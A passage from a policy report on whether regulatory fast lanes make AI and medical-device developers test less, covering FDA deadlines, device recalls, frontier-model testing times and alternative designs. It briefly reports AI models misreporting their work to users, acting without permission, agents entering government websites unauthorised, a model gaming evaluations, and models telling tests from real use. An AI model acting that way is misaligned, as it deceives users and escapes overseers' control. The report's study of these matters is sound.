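These results are easier to reconcile if we separate reviewers' deadline from the amount of work they can do before it, as Grabowski and Wang do when describing the 1992 law. A shorter deadline increases the risk of missing a problem, while more staff reduces that risk for any given deadline. The overall risk depends on which effect is larger.

As a hypothetical example, suppose checking an application takes 1,200 hours. Four reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on it will finish in ten weeks. If the regulator promises a decision in five weeks, the same four reviewers can do only half the work, and the regulator would need eight to do all of it.

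Hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten every step. The company still has to answer questions, and outside advisers have to read the evidence before they meet. Earlier dialogue helps by letting these steps happen sooner. If the FDA and the company agree before a trial on what it should measure, reviewers don't discover a disagreement in the last month of the review.

A deadline also affects only the reviews that would otherwise run past it. If reviewers finish a simple application in four months, a six-month limit changes nothing. This would explain why studies found more problems near deadlines but no clear link between problems and review length in general. Deadlines can put pressure on even well-staffed agencies. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and approvals still bunched before the deadline.

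No study has tested this explanation by changing either the number of reviewers or the deadline while keeping the other fixed. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the breakthrough programme, so it isn't a clear example of added capacity either. As with vouchers, speeding up some drugs may have slowed others, in which case the 23 percent figure partly reflects that delay.

The riskiest arrangement would be a much shorter deadline with the same staff or fewer, as in the FDA's one-to-two-month national priority reviews. An AI regulator that promised a quick decision to the first few applicants would face the same problem if they all filed in the same week.

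### What this says about developers' testing

The deadline studies provide very little evidence on whether developers test less. A drug company has normally finished its main trials before the FDA's review period begins, and it gets the same deadline whether or not it files before a rival. The December study comes closest to examining companies' behaviour, and it found no sign that they timed risky applications for when reviewers were busy.

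A rushed review could still change how much developers test if they know about the rush, but whether they test more or less depends on what they fear most. In the earlier worked example with a priority slot, a defect cost the developer $20 million if the reviewer caught it and $100 million if it reached users. If haste cuts the share of defects the reviewer catches from half to a quarter, the developer relies less on the reviewer and tests for 3.9 months instead of 2.8. With the extra testing, the chance that a defect reaches users rises only from 10 to about 11 percent.

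If being caught instead costs the developer $200 million, weaker review reduces its main reason to test. The developer cuts testing from 6.4 months to 5.7, and the public's risk rises from 4 to about 7 percent. This case may be more common for AI products that mainly harm people other than the customer, because the developer may pay little for that harm. A rushed review would then miss more unsafe products and also lead developers to test less.

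Chandra and colleagues found that the breakthrough programme made companies' trials less complex, and in the earlier version of their paper they found no sign that smaller trials explained the time saved. For some diseases, for example, the regulator can advise early on that a company may compare its patients with past ones instead of recruiting a new comparison group. This is less testing in one sense, but the regulator agrees to it in advance, so the company isn't cutting a corner.

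Trial size is also a poor predictor of later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues found no association between the number of trial participants and later withdrawals or boxed warnings, and Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs, Associated With More Postmarket Safety* reports a broadly similar result. These findings don't show that developers can safely run smaller trials, because the comparisons cover only drugs that the FDA approved, and companies may run larger trials when they already suspect a risk. Even a trial with several thousand people will normally miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, so a somewhat larger trial or a slower reviewer would often not have found the problems that appear after approval.

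## Is there direct evidence that AI developers test less when speed pays?

No published study appears to have measured whether a fast lane changes how much AI developers test before they submit. Developers seldom publish their testing plans, so outsiders can't tell which tests they dropped. Few AI fast lanes have lasted long enough to study.

Related research addresses other questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets a minimum safety standard for companies that build general-purpose AI, specialists that adapt it to particular uses, or both. A weak standard that binds only the specialists can backfire. However, companies in the model choose how safe and how capable to make a system, not when to file it. *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) studies a real fast lane, Germany's route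 for health apps, which may admit an app on initial evidence. It works out how a company could use early trial results to choose between the fast lane and permanent registration without raising the risk of wrongly concluding that its app works, but it doesn't measure how much companies test.

The nearest real-world evidence concerns AI medical devices, frontier models and the AI services that FedRAMP prioritised.

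### How AI medical devices reach the market

Apart from many low-risk products, a new medical device needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale in the United States. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) describes the three most common routes:

- Premarket Approval is mainly for high-risk devices and requires clinical trials showing that the device is safe and effective.
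- 510(k) clearance is for moderate-risk devices. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial.
- De Novo is for devices that have no equivalent but aren't risky enough to need full Premarket Approval. It may involve some trials.

Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k), so most can reach patients without a prospective trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence spread, because a company can claim equivalence to a device that never had a rigorous clinical test.

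Breakthrough status is the fast lane for devices, and companies on all three routes can apply. The FDA aims to answer each request within 60 days. By 30 June 2026 it had granted the status 1,320 times and authorised 210 of the devices for sale, including AI tools that flag sepsis or look for heart disease in electrocardiograms. Granting the status to one company doesn't stop another from getting it.

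The time saved depends heavily on the route. *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices* gives these average decision times, with the breakthrough figures covering 2018 to 2024:

| Route | Breakthrough devices | Other devices | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 152 days | 150 days | None |
| De Novo | 262 days | 338 days | 76 |
| Premarket Approval | 230 days | 399 days | 169 |

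Nearly every AI device goes through 510(k) review, where breakthrough status saves no time on average. The status still brings early advice and may impress investors, but a developer that dropped a hospital from its trial to get a faster review would probably gain nothing.

A pioneer with no equivalent device already on the market has more to gain from Breakthrough status. Its De Novo review takes 188 days longer on average than a follower's 510(k) review, and Breakthrough status cuts that gap to 112 days. These averages compare different kinds of device, so they are only a rough guide, but they fit Stern's finding that pioneers start at a disadvantage. Breakthrough status seems to reduce that disadvantage without putting the pioneer ahead.

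### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements.

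Of the 182 recalls, 43.4 percent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That is a share of recalls, not of AI devices. It exaggerates how early the problems appeared, because many of the devices were new. A device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year.

Lee and colleagues also ran a survival analysis, which accounts for the devices' different ages. About 3.4 percent of devices had their first recall within a year, roughly twice the annual rate of about 1.6 percent over the next two years.

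Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues took the validation information from the FDA's public summaries, which may have left out tests that some companies did. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls.

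A second study found a weaker link between validation and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. Companies had recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical study and 7.8 percent of those without one, but the gap nearly closed after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without.

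For devices whose records didn't reveal whether a study existed, the adjusted recall rate was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52. Ren and colleagues still treat this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80 percent probability that an effect was real. However, their estimate may understate a true effect, because they controlled for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch, and poor validation may have caused some of those problems. Both studies drew on the FDA's list of AI devices, so the second is partly a reanalysis of the same devices.

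### Racing, weak requirements or closer watching?

Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed listed companies to launch faster, and they call for more research. If they are right, that would be evidence that pressure for speed leads to worse products. Their figures offer some support. Among recalled devices, 97 percent of those from smaller listed companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78 percent for established listed companies and 40 percent for private ones. Smaller listed companies may feel the most pressure to show investors a product, but they may also be the least able to pay for a trial.

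Neither study measured how close a company's rivals were or how quickly it had filed, and listed companies differ from private ones in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2 percent of standalone software. If listed companies make more of the devices with hardware, such as scanners, that could explain much of their higher recall rate, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for it. A company with many customers also hears about faults sooner.

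Closer monitoring could plausibly explain the listed companies' recalls, because manufacturers start most recalls themselves. A company with a good complaints department may recall a product whose faults a less careful company would never notice. But closer monitoring doesn't easily explain why devices without validation fared worse, unless companies monitor those devices more closely because they know less about them.

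Weak entry requirements explain the missing validation more simply than competition does. If the FDA doesn't require a clinical study, a company may skip it whether or not it has a rival, and that alone isn't cutting a corner. A competitor could make the company even less willing to do an optional study, but the recall data can't separate that effect from the effect of the rules.

Ren and colleagues found that, of the problems they examined, those with how people used a device were most strongly linked to recalls. They suggest these problems may arise when hospitals use a device in settings its maker didn't anticipate. The invented stroke system failed this way on older scanners, and broader testing might have revealed the fault. The recall records don't show why the original testing was narrow.

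Even thorough testing may not prevent many serious recalls. Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues found no major, consistent link between serious recalls of high-risk devices and the clinical evidence behind them, according to a RAPS report on their *JAMA* study. High-risk devices normally need clinical trials, so the study mostly compared stronger trials with weaker ones and is less informative about AI devices that never had a trial.

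A more direct study would use the FDA's narrow product codes, as Stern did, and compare AI devices whose makers had a rival about to file with devices whose makers had none. It would need to count the hospitals and patients in each company's tests as well as later recalls.

### The evidence behind breakthrough devices

Breakthrough devices are a natural place to look for evidence of whether a fast lane encourages companies to test less. Craven (2025), in *Study*, describes research in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, who examined 75 therapeutic devices with breakthrough status that the FDA authorised between January 2016 and September 2024. The sample wasn't specific to AI, and it left out diagnostic devices, which include most medical AI.

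The FDA took an average of 226 days to review a device, or 243 days for high-risk ones. It met its target for 22 of the 30 high-risk devices that had one. The evidence it received was often thin:

- Eight of the 75 devices had no clinical testing before authorisation.
- Companies ran 75 main studies of the other 67 devices. About half assigned treatments at random, and only five had a safety measure as their main outcome.
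- The median follow-up was six months.
- Half of the main outcomes were surrogates, meaning stand-ins such as a scan result instead of a direct benefit to the patient.
- Of the 66 outcomes that companies tested statistically, 12 fell short of the goal.

The FDA required 46 follow-up studies of 30 of the devices, and about four in ten of the studies were delayed. Companies had recalled nine of the 75 devices, which had been on the market for an average of 2.4 years.

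The six-month follow-up and the scarcity of safety outcomes matter most for patients, because harms that develop slowly would appear only after launch. But Kadakia and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so their study can't show whether breakthrough status made testing less thorough. The programme also allows the FDA to accept more uncertainty at approval. In Ohio State College of Medicine's *Research examines FDA-designated "breakthrough" devices*, Vinay Rathi, one of the researchers, asks the regulator for more rigorous assessment and doesn't accuse companies of rushing.

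Recall rates are just as hard to interpret. Walter Johnson, who wrote the Stanford Law School analysis, found that companies had recalled 17 of 160 authorised breakthrough devices by mid-2025, with only one recall in the most serious class. Johnson also cites a 2020 study that found companies recalled priority-review devices earlier and more often than standard-review ones. Haste could explain that difference, but so could the novelty of the devices. A better comparison would include companies that applied for breakthrough status and failed to get it, but the FDA keeps their names confidential.

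Johnson mainly worries that protection from lawsuits could weaken the incentive to test. Federal law protects devices with Premarket Approval from many lawsuits under state law, apparently even if the FDA sped up the review. In the earlier example, a defect that reached users cost the developer $100 million. If legal protection halved that cost, the developer competing for a slot would test for 2.0 months instead of 4.8, and the chance of a remaining defect would double to 24 percent. Few AI devices go through Premarket Approval, so few have this protection now.

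### Testing times for frontier models

The clearest reports of shorter testing come from companies that build frontier models. These companies compete for customers, not for a place in a regulator's queue, so their behaviour shows the effect of market pressure.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate a newer model, o3. The *Financial Times*'s sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

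The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter and, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), described less thorough tests with fewer resources as well as less time. A shorter schedule alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI did less testing, so these details make the report the best evidence that an AI developer under competitive pressure gave up safety work. However, its sources are anonymous, it covers only one company, and GPT-4's six months may have been unusually long.

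When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, the company referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3, which describes the model's tests and risks, that its internal safety group had reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. That suggests the tests found no severe danger, but people who think the tests were too short have little reason to trust that result.

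The April 2025 version of the framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to them, and announce it publicly. The clause shows that a leading developer expected a rival's release to affect its own standards. However, it concerns safeguards more than testing time, and the duty to announce an adjustment makes it easier to detect than a quietly shortened test.

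Outside testers have sometimes had little time too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the final one in February 2025. Last-minute changes to a model could make test results out of date before the public sees them.

*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives unusually exact dates for the testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access and 11 days after sending the updated versions.

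Those three weeks gave SecureBio time to find a weakness and OpenAI time to fix it. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the public would probably have had some protection anyway. But a tester with only a day or two might have found the problem too late for OpenAI to fix it before launch.

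These cases don't establish a trend, because METR and SecureBio test for different things, and a week with one model can't be compared directly with three weeks with another. The pace of releases does limit testing, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, 11 weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. At that pace, the company could test the second model for six months only if it started long before launching the first. Closely related models may need less new testing, depending on how much their behaviour has changed.

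More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. METR had good access, including to the final version of the model and a record of its reasoning, but running the same tests for longer would have produced more results that were just as hard to interpret.

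Outside testers also depend on the developers they evaluate. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary before publication, because METR had received confidential information. OpenAI says it gives outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safety measures, and it can also limit that access. Testers who want access to the next model may hesitate to complain about a short deadline, so public complaints could understate the problem.

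### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, even using outside services when that might be unsafe.

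This is good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always lead developers to cut corners on safety. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks, which customers would have paid for, and OpenAI had a launch date in mind. Its testing was still thorough enough to find the problems, and its managers acted on the results.

The circumstances were unusual, however. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. Another incident then would have been especially damaging. Several competitors were also calling for a slowdown, so OpenAI may have worried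 less about falling behind. And it waited only seven weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The faults in GPT-6.1 would also have affected paying customers directly. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that markets discipline companies better when a product harms its buyers than when it harms outsiders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also argues that a race for market share distorts how frontier developers divide their investment between safety and other research. On this reasoning, a company might hold back an agent that misleads its users but take more chances with a model that could help someone build a weapon. A single withheld model can't confirm this, but the argument suggests caution about extending the case to other dangers.

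Researchers who welcomed the decision still wanted an outside check. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said people need a way to find out how companies make such choices, which shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. Without such a check, the public learns of a failed test only if the company decides to announce it. The public is much less likely to learn that a company released a model despite a poor result or never ran the test.

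### Security of the AI services that FedRAMP prioritised

FedRAMP's AI track is an actual fast lane for AI developers, but there is hardly any evidence on its results. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing security problems in the AI services it prioritised with those in other cloud services. The lack of reported failures isn't very reassuring yet, because FedRAMP certified the first of these services only in January 2026.

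ChatGPT Enterprise started with less security assurance than agencies usually require. FedRAMP prioritised it for the Low level, which on the traditional route involves about 156 security controls, compared with about 323 for Moderate, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult. Of the authorisations that the 24 largest agencies relied on in April 2023, fewer than 7 percent were at the low levels. But OpenAI reached Moderate within a few months, so this looks more like meeting the requirements in stages than cutting corners.

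The 20x route has no fixed list of controls. Its automated checks might be weaker than documented controls, or they might be stronger because they can run far more often than a person can update a document. Researchers could find out by comparing the number of serious unrepaired weaknesses in services at the same level on each route. Some of the necessary evidence already exists in OpenAI's security package, which agencies can request but which isn't public.

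Even a clear difference between the routes would concern only data protection, since FedRAMP doesn't review how a model behaves.

### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The table rates the evidence on each of the four conditions for harm through the developer channel.

| Evidence | Speed is valuable | Being earlier wins the reward | Safety testing shrinks | Problems get past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
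| Recalls of AI medical devices | Not measured | Not measured | Weak: validation is often missing, but the rules allow this | Moderate: companies recalled 60 of 950 devices |
| Breakthrough devices | Moderate, but no time saved on the usual AI route | Weak: places are not limited | Weak: thin evidence, with no comparison group | Moderate: companies recalled 9 of 75 devices |
| Frontier models | Strong, because of the market | Moderate: developers fear falling behind rivals | Moderate for o3; GPT-6.1 points the other way | Does not apply: no US regulator has to approve a release |
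| FedRAMP's AI services | Moderate: direct sales to agencies | Weak: no limit on places | None | None |

The evidence is weakest on whether being earlier wins a regulatory reward, because none of these developers was clearly competing for a limited number of places. The reports about o3 come closest to showing that safety testing shrinks under pressure, but OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission to release the model. A developer that has to satisfy a reviewer might protect its testing better, because a weak application could delay it by more time than it saved by cutting tests. Or it might do only the tests the reviewer asks for, as many makers of AI medical devices seem to have done.

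## How could fast lanes reward safety instead of haste?

In the worked example, the developer stopped testing once the chance of a remaining defect had fallen to

p = (c + hS) / (kL)

Here c is the cost of a month's delay, S is the value of the slot, and h is how much filing a month sooner raises the chance of getting it. k is how quickly testing removes risk, and L is what a defect costs the developer. Under the invented figures, the chance of a defect was 12 percent with a first-come slot and 8 percent without one.

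A regulator can keep its fast lane and still change most of these terms. It can remove the advantage of filing early, reward extra testing, reduce the value of the slot or increase the penalties for defects. It can also refuse to queue an application until testing is finished.

### A place in the queue only for finished work

For the stroke-spotting system described earlier, a completeness gate might require results from six hospitals, including at least two with older scanners, and a list of every fault the company knows about. A company that left out the hospitals with older scanners could still file in March, but its place in the queue would date from the day it supplied the missing results.

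With the gate, developers would still race to meet the standard and file on the day they did, so the standard would largely determine how much everyone tests. In the worked example, if meeting the standard took eight months, the chance of a defect would be 5.4 percent. For an even chance of the $8 million slot, the developer would accept quite a demanding standard, testing for up to about 11 months. If the standard took longer than that to meet, the developer would do better to use the ordinary route, where it would file after 6.4 months.

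The US electricity industry has tried something similar on a large scale. A company that wants to connect a solar farm or gas plant to the grid must wait while the grid operator studies what new lines and equipment the connection needs. Operators used to study requests in order of arrival. An early place in line cost little, so companies filed for projects they had barely begun to plan. By the end of 2022, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), more than 10,000 projects were waiting. Their total capacity was over 2,000 gigawatts, more than the combined capacity of all the power plants then running in the country.

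FERC's Order No. 2023, issued in July 2023, replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served" for projects seeking to connect to the power grid. Grid operators now collect requests during a window, rank them equally and study them together. To enter, a company normally has to show that it controls 90 percent of the land it needs. It also pays deposits that grow as the study proceeds, and can face a penalty if it pulls out late. Operators face fines for late studies, which puts time pressure on the reviewers.

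It is too early to say how well this has worked. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* report counted about 2,300 gigawatts waiting in the queues at the end of 2024, 12 percent less than a year before. The order may have little to do with the drop, because many operators were only starting to apply it then and some had moved to group studies years earlier. Land and deposits also show only that a company is serious and has money, not that it does its engineering well.

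An AI regulator would run into the same problem if its staff only counted documents. A developer could meet the standard on paper with a weak trial, just as a generic drug company can hold first place with a poorly run study. Checking quality before the review begins takes staff time, and companies will press officials to skip it, as Lilly reportedly did with the FDA's 60-day check. A detailed standard also costs small companies proportionally more.

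Nobody yet knows what the standard for frontier models should contain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, which would be a completeness gate for whole models. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. Lifland would still give the government power to block a model.

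METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it said the models had plausibly already crossed. The evaluators had extensive private data and could still only call this plausible, so an official checking applications for completeness will struggle to make such judgments.

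### Making the filing date irrelevant

A batch window deals with h directly, because the order of filing within it doesn't count. The best-known argument for it comes from finance. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, studies trading firms that profit when a stock-index future moves in Chicago an instant before a matching fund moves in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to be faster than one another, including about $300 million on a cable that saved three thousandths of a second.

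Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and match them all at a single price. A firm that was one ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed in only about one auction in a thousand. In the others, it would have to offer a better price. Few exchanges have adopted the idea for their main trading. Taiwan's exchange had long used batch auctions but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

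A regulator could do the same with months. In the worked example, h would be zero and the chance of a defect would fall from 12 percent back to 8 percent.

That assumes the developer can comfortably make the closing date. Suppose the window never reopens and each entrant has an even chance of the slot. Missing the window then costs the developer $4 million on average, while stopping its tests a month early costs only about $0.3 million. A developer running late would therefore cut its testing, if necessary to as little as 3.0 months, at which point the chance of a defect is 19 percent. For that developer, the single window is worse than a first-come slot. FedRAMP's 2024 framework had this kind of closing date.

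Recurring windows mostly solve the problem. If one opens every three months with the same odds, the developer won't file before it has tested for 5.0 months, because until then the benefit of three more months of testing outweighs the harm from the delay. It would test for between 5.0 and 8.0 months, depending on where the dates fell, and the risk would average 8 percent. However, some finished products would have to wait for the next window.

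The regulator must still decide what to do if it receives more good applications during a window than it has places. It can let the applicants share the reward, as the FDA did with generic companies that filed on the same first day, or it can draw lots. A lottery is cheap to run and hard to influence, but a company could enter several near-identical versions of one system or apply through affiliates, so each corporate group should get only one entry. A lottery may also select a product that nobody urgently needs.

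Application windows can also attract a flood of requests. When California's main grid operator opened one in April 2023, it received more than 500 requests totalling about 350 gigawatts, nearly seven times the highest demand it had ever served. A lottery that didn't require complete applications would probably have a similar problem, since a thin application would have the same odds as a thorough one.

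### Slots for everyone who qualifies

The regulator could avoid choosing by giving a slot to every developer that meets the standard, which again makes h zero. Priority review vouchers and breakthrough status for devices already work this way, as does FedRAMP's 20x route now that it is open to all.

Even if a regulator sets no limit on places in a fast lane, limited review capacity can bring back the race to file first. Suppose the regulator can run three eight-week reviews at a time and nine developers qualify in the same week. The last three will wait 16 weeks for their reviews to start. A developer that expects this delay has a reason to file before the others. To prevent this, the regulator has to hire enough reviewers for the busiest month or start reviews in batches.

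Companies would also put effort into qualifying. They could split one product into several applications or describe an ordinary system in terms the criteria favour, much as some drug companies defined narrow subgroups of common diseases to get orphan-drug benefits. Officials may then tighten the criteria to limit how many qualify, and developers who expect this would want to file before the change.

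A fast lane that admits everyone gives pioneers no advantage over their followers. If the aim is to compensate companies for going first, this design may need a separate payment, like the nuclear prizes in the ADVANCE Act.

### Ranking applicants by their evidence

All the designs so far at best remove the race or limit its effects. A regulator that ranks applicants by the quality of their evidence can turn the reward round. Suppose each extra month of testing raises the chance of a slot by 12.5 percentage points, the same amount as filing a month sooner did in the original example. The slot now pays the developer to wait, so the term changes sign:

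p = (c − hS) / (kL) = (2 − 1) / 25 = 4 percent

The developer files after 9.2 months. A slot that used to cost 1.6 months of testing adds 2.8 months instead.

The regulator has to keep the slot's value modest. If the slot were worth $16 million, a month of testing would earn the developer as much as the delay cost it, and the developer would keep testing until more evidence no longer improved its rank. The overspending that Loury found in patent races could then appear in testing, as each company added studies to keep up with the others. Some of the extra testing would make products safer, but users would wait longer for products that were already good enough, and people could die waiting for a system that spots strokes.

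When California's grid operator received a large number of connection requests, it scored them on commercial interest, project viability and the needs of the grid, and studied the highest-scoring ones first. FedRAMP ranked AI services by demand in 2024. Neither scheme ranked applicants by safety, which is much harder to do.

The score would need to reward developers for how much their tests could have revealed. If it counted months or patients, a company could score well by running a long, easy trial. If it counted good results, a company could run 20 benchmarks and submit the best five. A better score would credit a developer for testing on older scanners, whatever the result, and for listing every planned test in advance. This would be one of the more expensive designs to run, because reviewers would still have to compare different kinds of testing and losing companies would contest the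 scores. Some frontier models can also distinguish tests from real use, and a score based on their test results would reward that ability.

### Taking the slot away

A regulator could let a developer keep its slot only if its application holds up under review. Generic drug rules already have a similar condition, since a first applicant can forfeit its exclusivity by taking too long to win approval.

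Losing the slot is a weak deterrent on its own. In the version of the worked example where the reviewer catches half of all defects and a caught defect costs the developer $20 million, the developer tests for 2.8 months and has a 20 percent chance of a defect. If it also loses its slot when the reviewer catches a defect, it tests for 3.0 months and the chance falls to about 19 percent. The effect is small because the slot is worth only $8 million and the developer may not have won it anyway. To change behaviour much, the regulator would have to add a heavier penalty, such as sending the application to the back of the ordinary queue.

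Han and colleagues modelled the extreme case, in which a penalty can stop an unsafe developer completely, even if it also stops the safe developer that imposes it. When the final prize is large, such a penalty favours safe behaviour at every level of risk where racing harms the group, which is 33 to 78 percent with the speed advantage in their example. A regulator, unlike a developer, doesn't fall behind in the race by punishing, but penalties this strong could hold back useful products if the danger is small.

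A developer that loses its place in the fast lane whenever a test goes badly has a reason not to run the test. A safer rule would let a company that finds and reports a fault keep its place while it makes repairs, and would reserve forfeiture for undisclosed results. To enforce this, the regulator would need to know which tests took place. US law has required companies to register most later-stage drug trials in a public database since 2007, and AI developers could register their planned tests the same way. They could still run quick trials in private and register only the tests they expected to pass, so the rule would also need inspections or whistleblower protections.

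### More reviewers, and a second look

Hiring more reviewers speeds up the ordinary queue, which makes the slot less valuable. In the worked example, if the slot saved one month instead of four, it would be worth $2 million. The developer would then test for 6.0 months, with a 9 percent chance of a defect, which is close to the result with no slot. FedRAMP did roughly this when it cleared its backlog, though it also changed what reviewers checked.

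Hiring more reviewers would benefit almost everyone, but someone has to pay for them. The FDA's voucher fees suggested that 22 reviewers would cost about $11 million, but an AI regulator may not find 22 qualified people to hire. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's study of a single company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work, to answer one main question. The people who can do this work could also work for the developers. Quick reviews might tempt companies to file early and let the regulator find their mistakes, so extra reviewers work best when applications must first pass a completeness check.

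Cohen and colleagues, who found the December surge in drug approvals, suggest holding some drugs approved during busy periods for a second review before the final go-ahead. They also suggest making regulators spread approvals more evenly over the year. Both ideas address haste by reviewers but leave the developer's reward for filing first unchanged.

A second review can lead developers to test less. Suppose it raises the share of defects caught from half to three quarters, and being caught still costs the developer only $20 million. The developer, relying on the reviewers, tests for 1.2 months and files with a 30 percent chance of a defect. The public is still somewhat better off, because the chance of a defect getting past both reviews is 7.5 percent, down from 10 percent. If being caught cost the developer as much as a defect that reached users, it would test for 4.8 months, and the chance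 of a defect reaching users would be 3 percent.

Officials could avoid the second review by changing when they approve products. If the rule covered approvals in the last week before a deadline, many would probably come eight days before it. Reviewing a random sample of other approvals as well would help, but it would delay some sound products. The second team would also need staff, and taking them from first reviews would make those reviews more rushed.

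### Making defects cost more

Stronger liability raises L, the amount a defect costs the developer. In the worked example, raising L from $100 million to $150 million would cancel the effect of the slot and bring the risk back to 8 percent.

Some people would rely on liability instead of advance approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, wants product liability to discipline AI companies. The EU's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

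Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both regulation and liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, and agrees that liability alone isn't enough. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. But in a race, developers might all shorten their tests, and if a court judged care by what other developers do, a company could cut corners and still look reasonable.

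A company also can't lose more than it owns. If the developer in the example had only $60 million, it would treat that as the most a defect could cost and file with a 20 percent chance of a defect. Large companies could exploit this limit by putting a risky product in a thinly funded subsidiary. Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem by putting an insurer's money at stake. But if the premium doesn't depend on testing, the insured developer has even less reason to test than before. Insurers would need a record of past failures to set a sensible price, and little such record exists for new kinds of AI. Start-ups would find the premiums hardest to pay.

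Liability works slowly and only for harms that someone can trace. A hospital might notice that a system missed strokes, but a victim of a cyberattack is much less likely to learn which model the attackers used.

### Assessors inside the company

Assessors who work inside the company during development may notice that a test was never run, while a reviewer who arrives at the end sees only the tests the developer chose to report. Embedding assessors addresses the developer channel more directly than the other designs do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI began trying it in the autumn of 2026.

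Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others. The company says evaluators need expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess.

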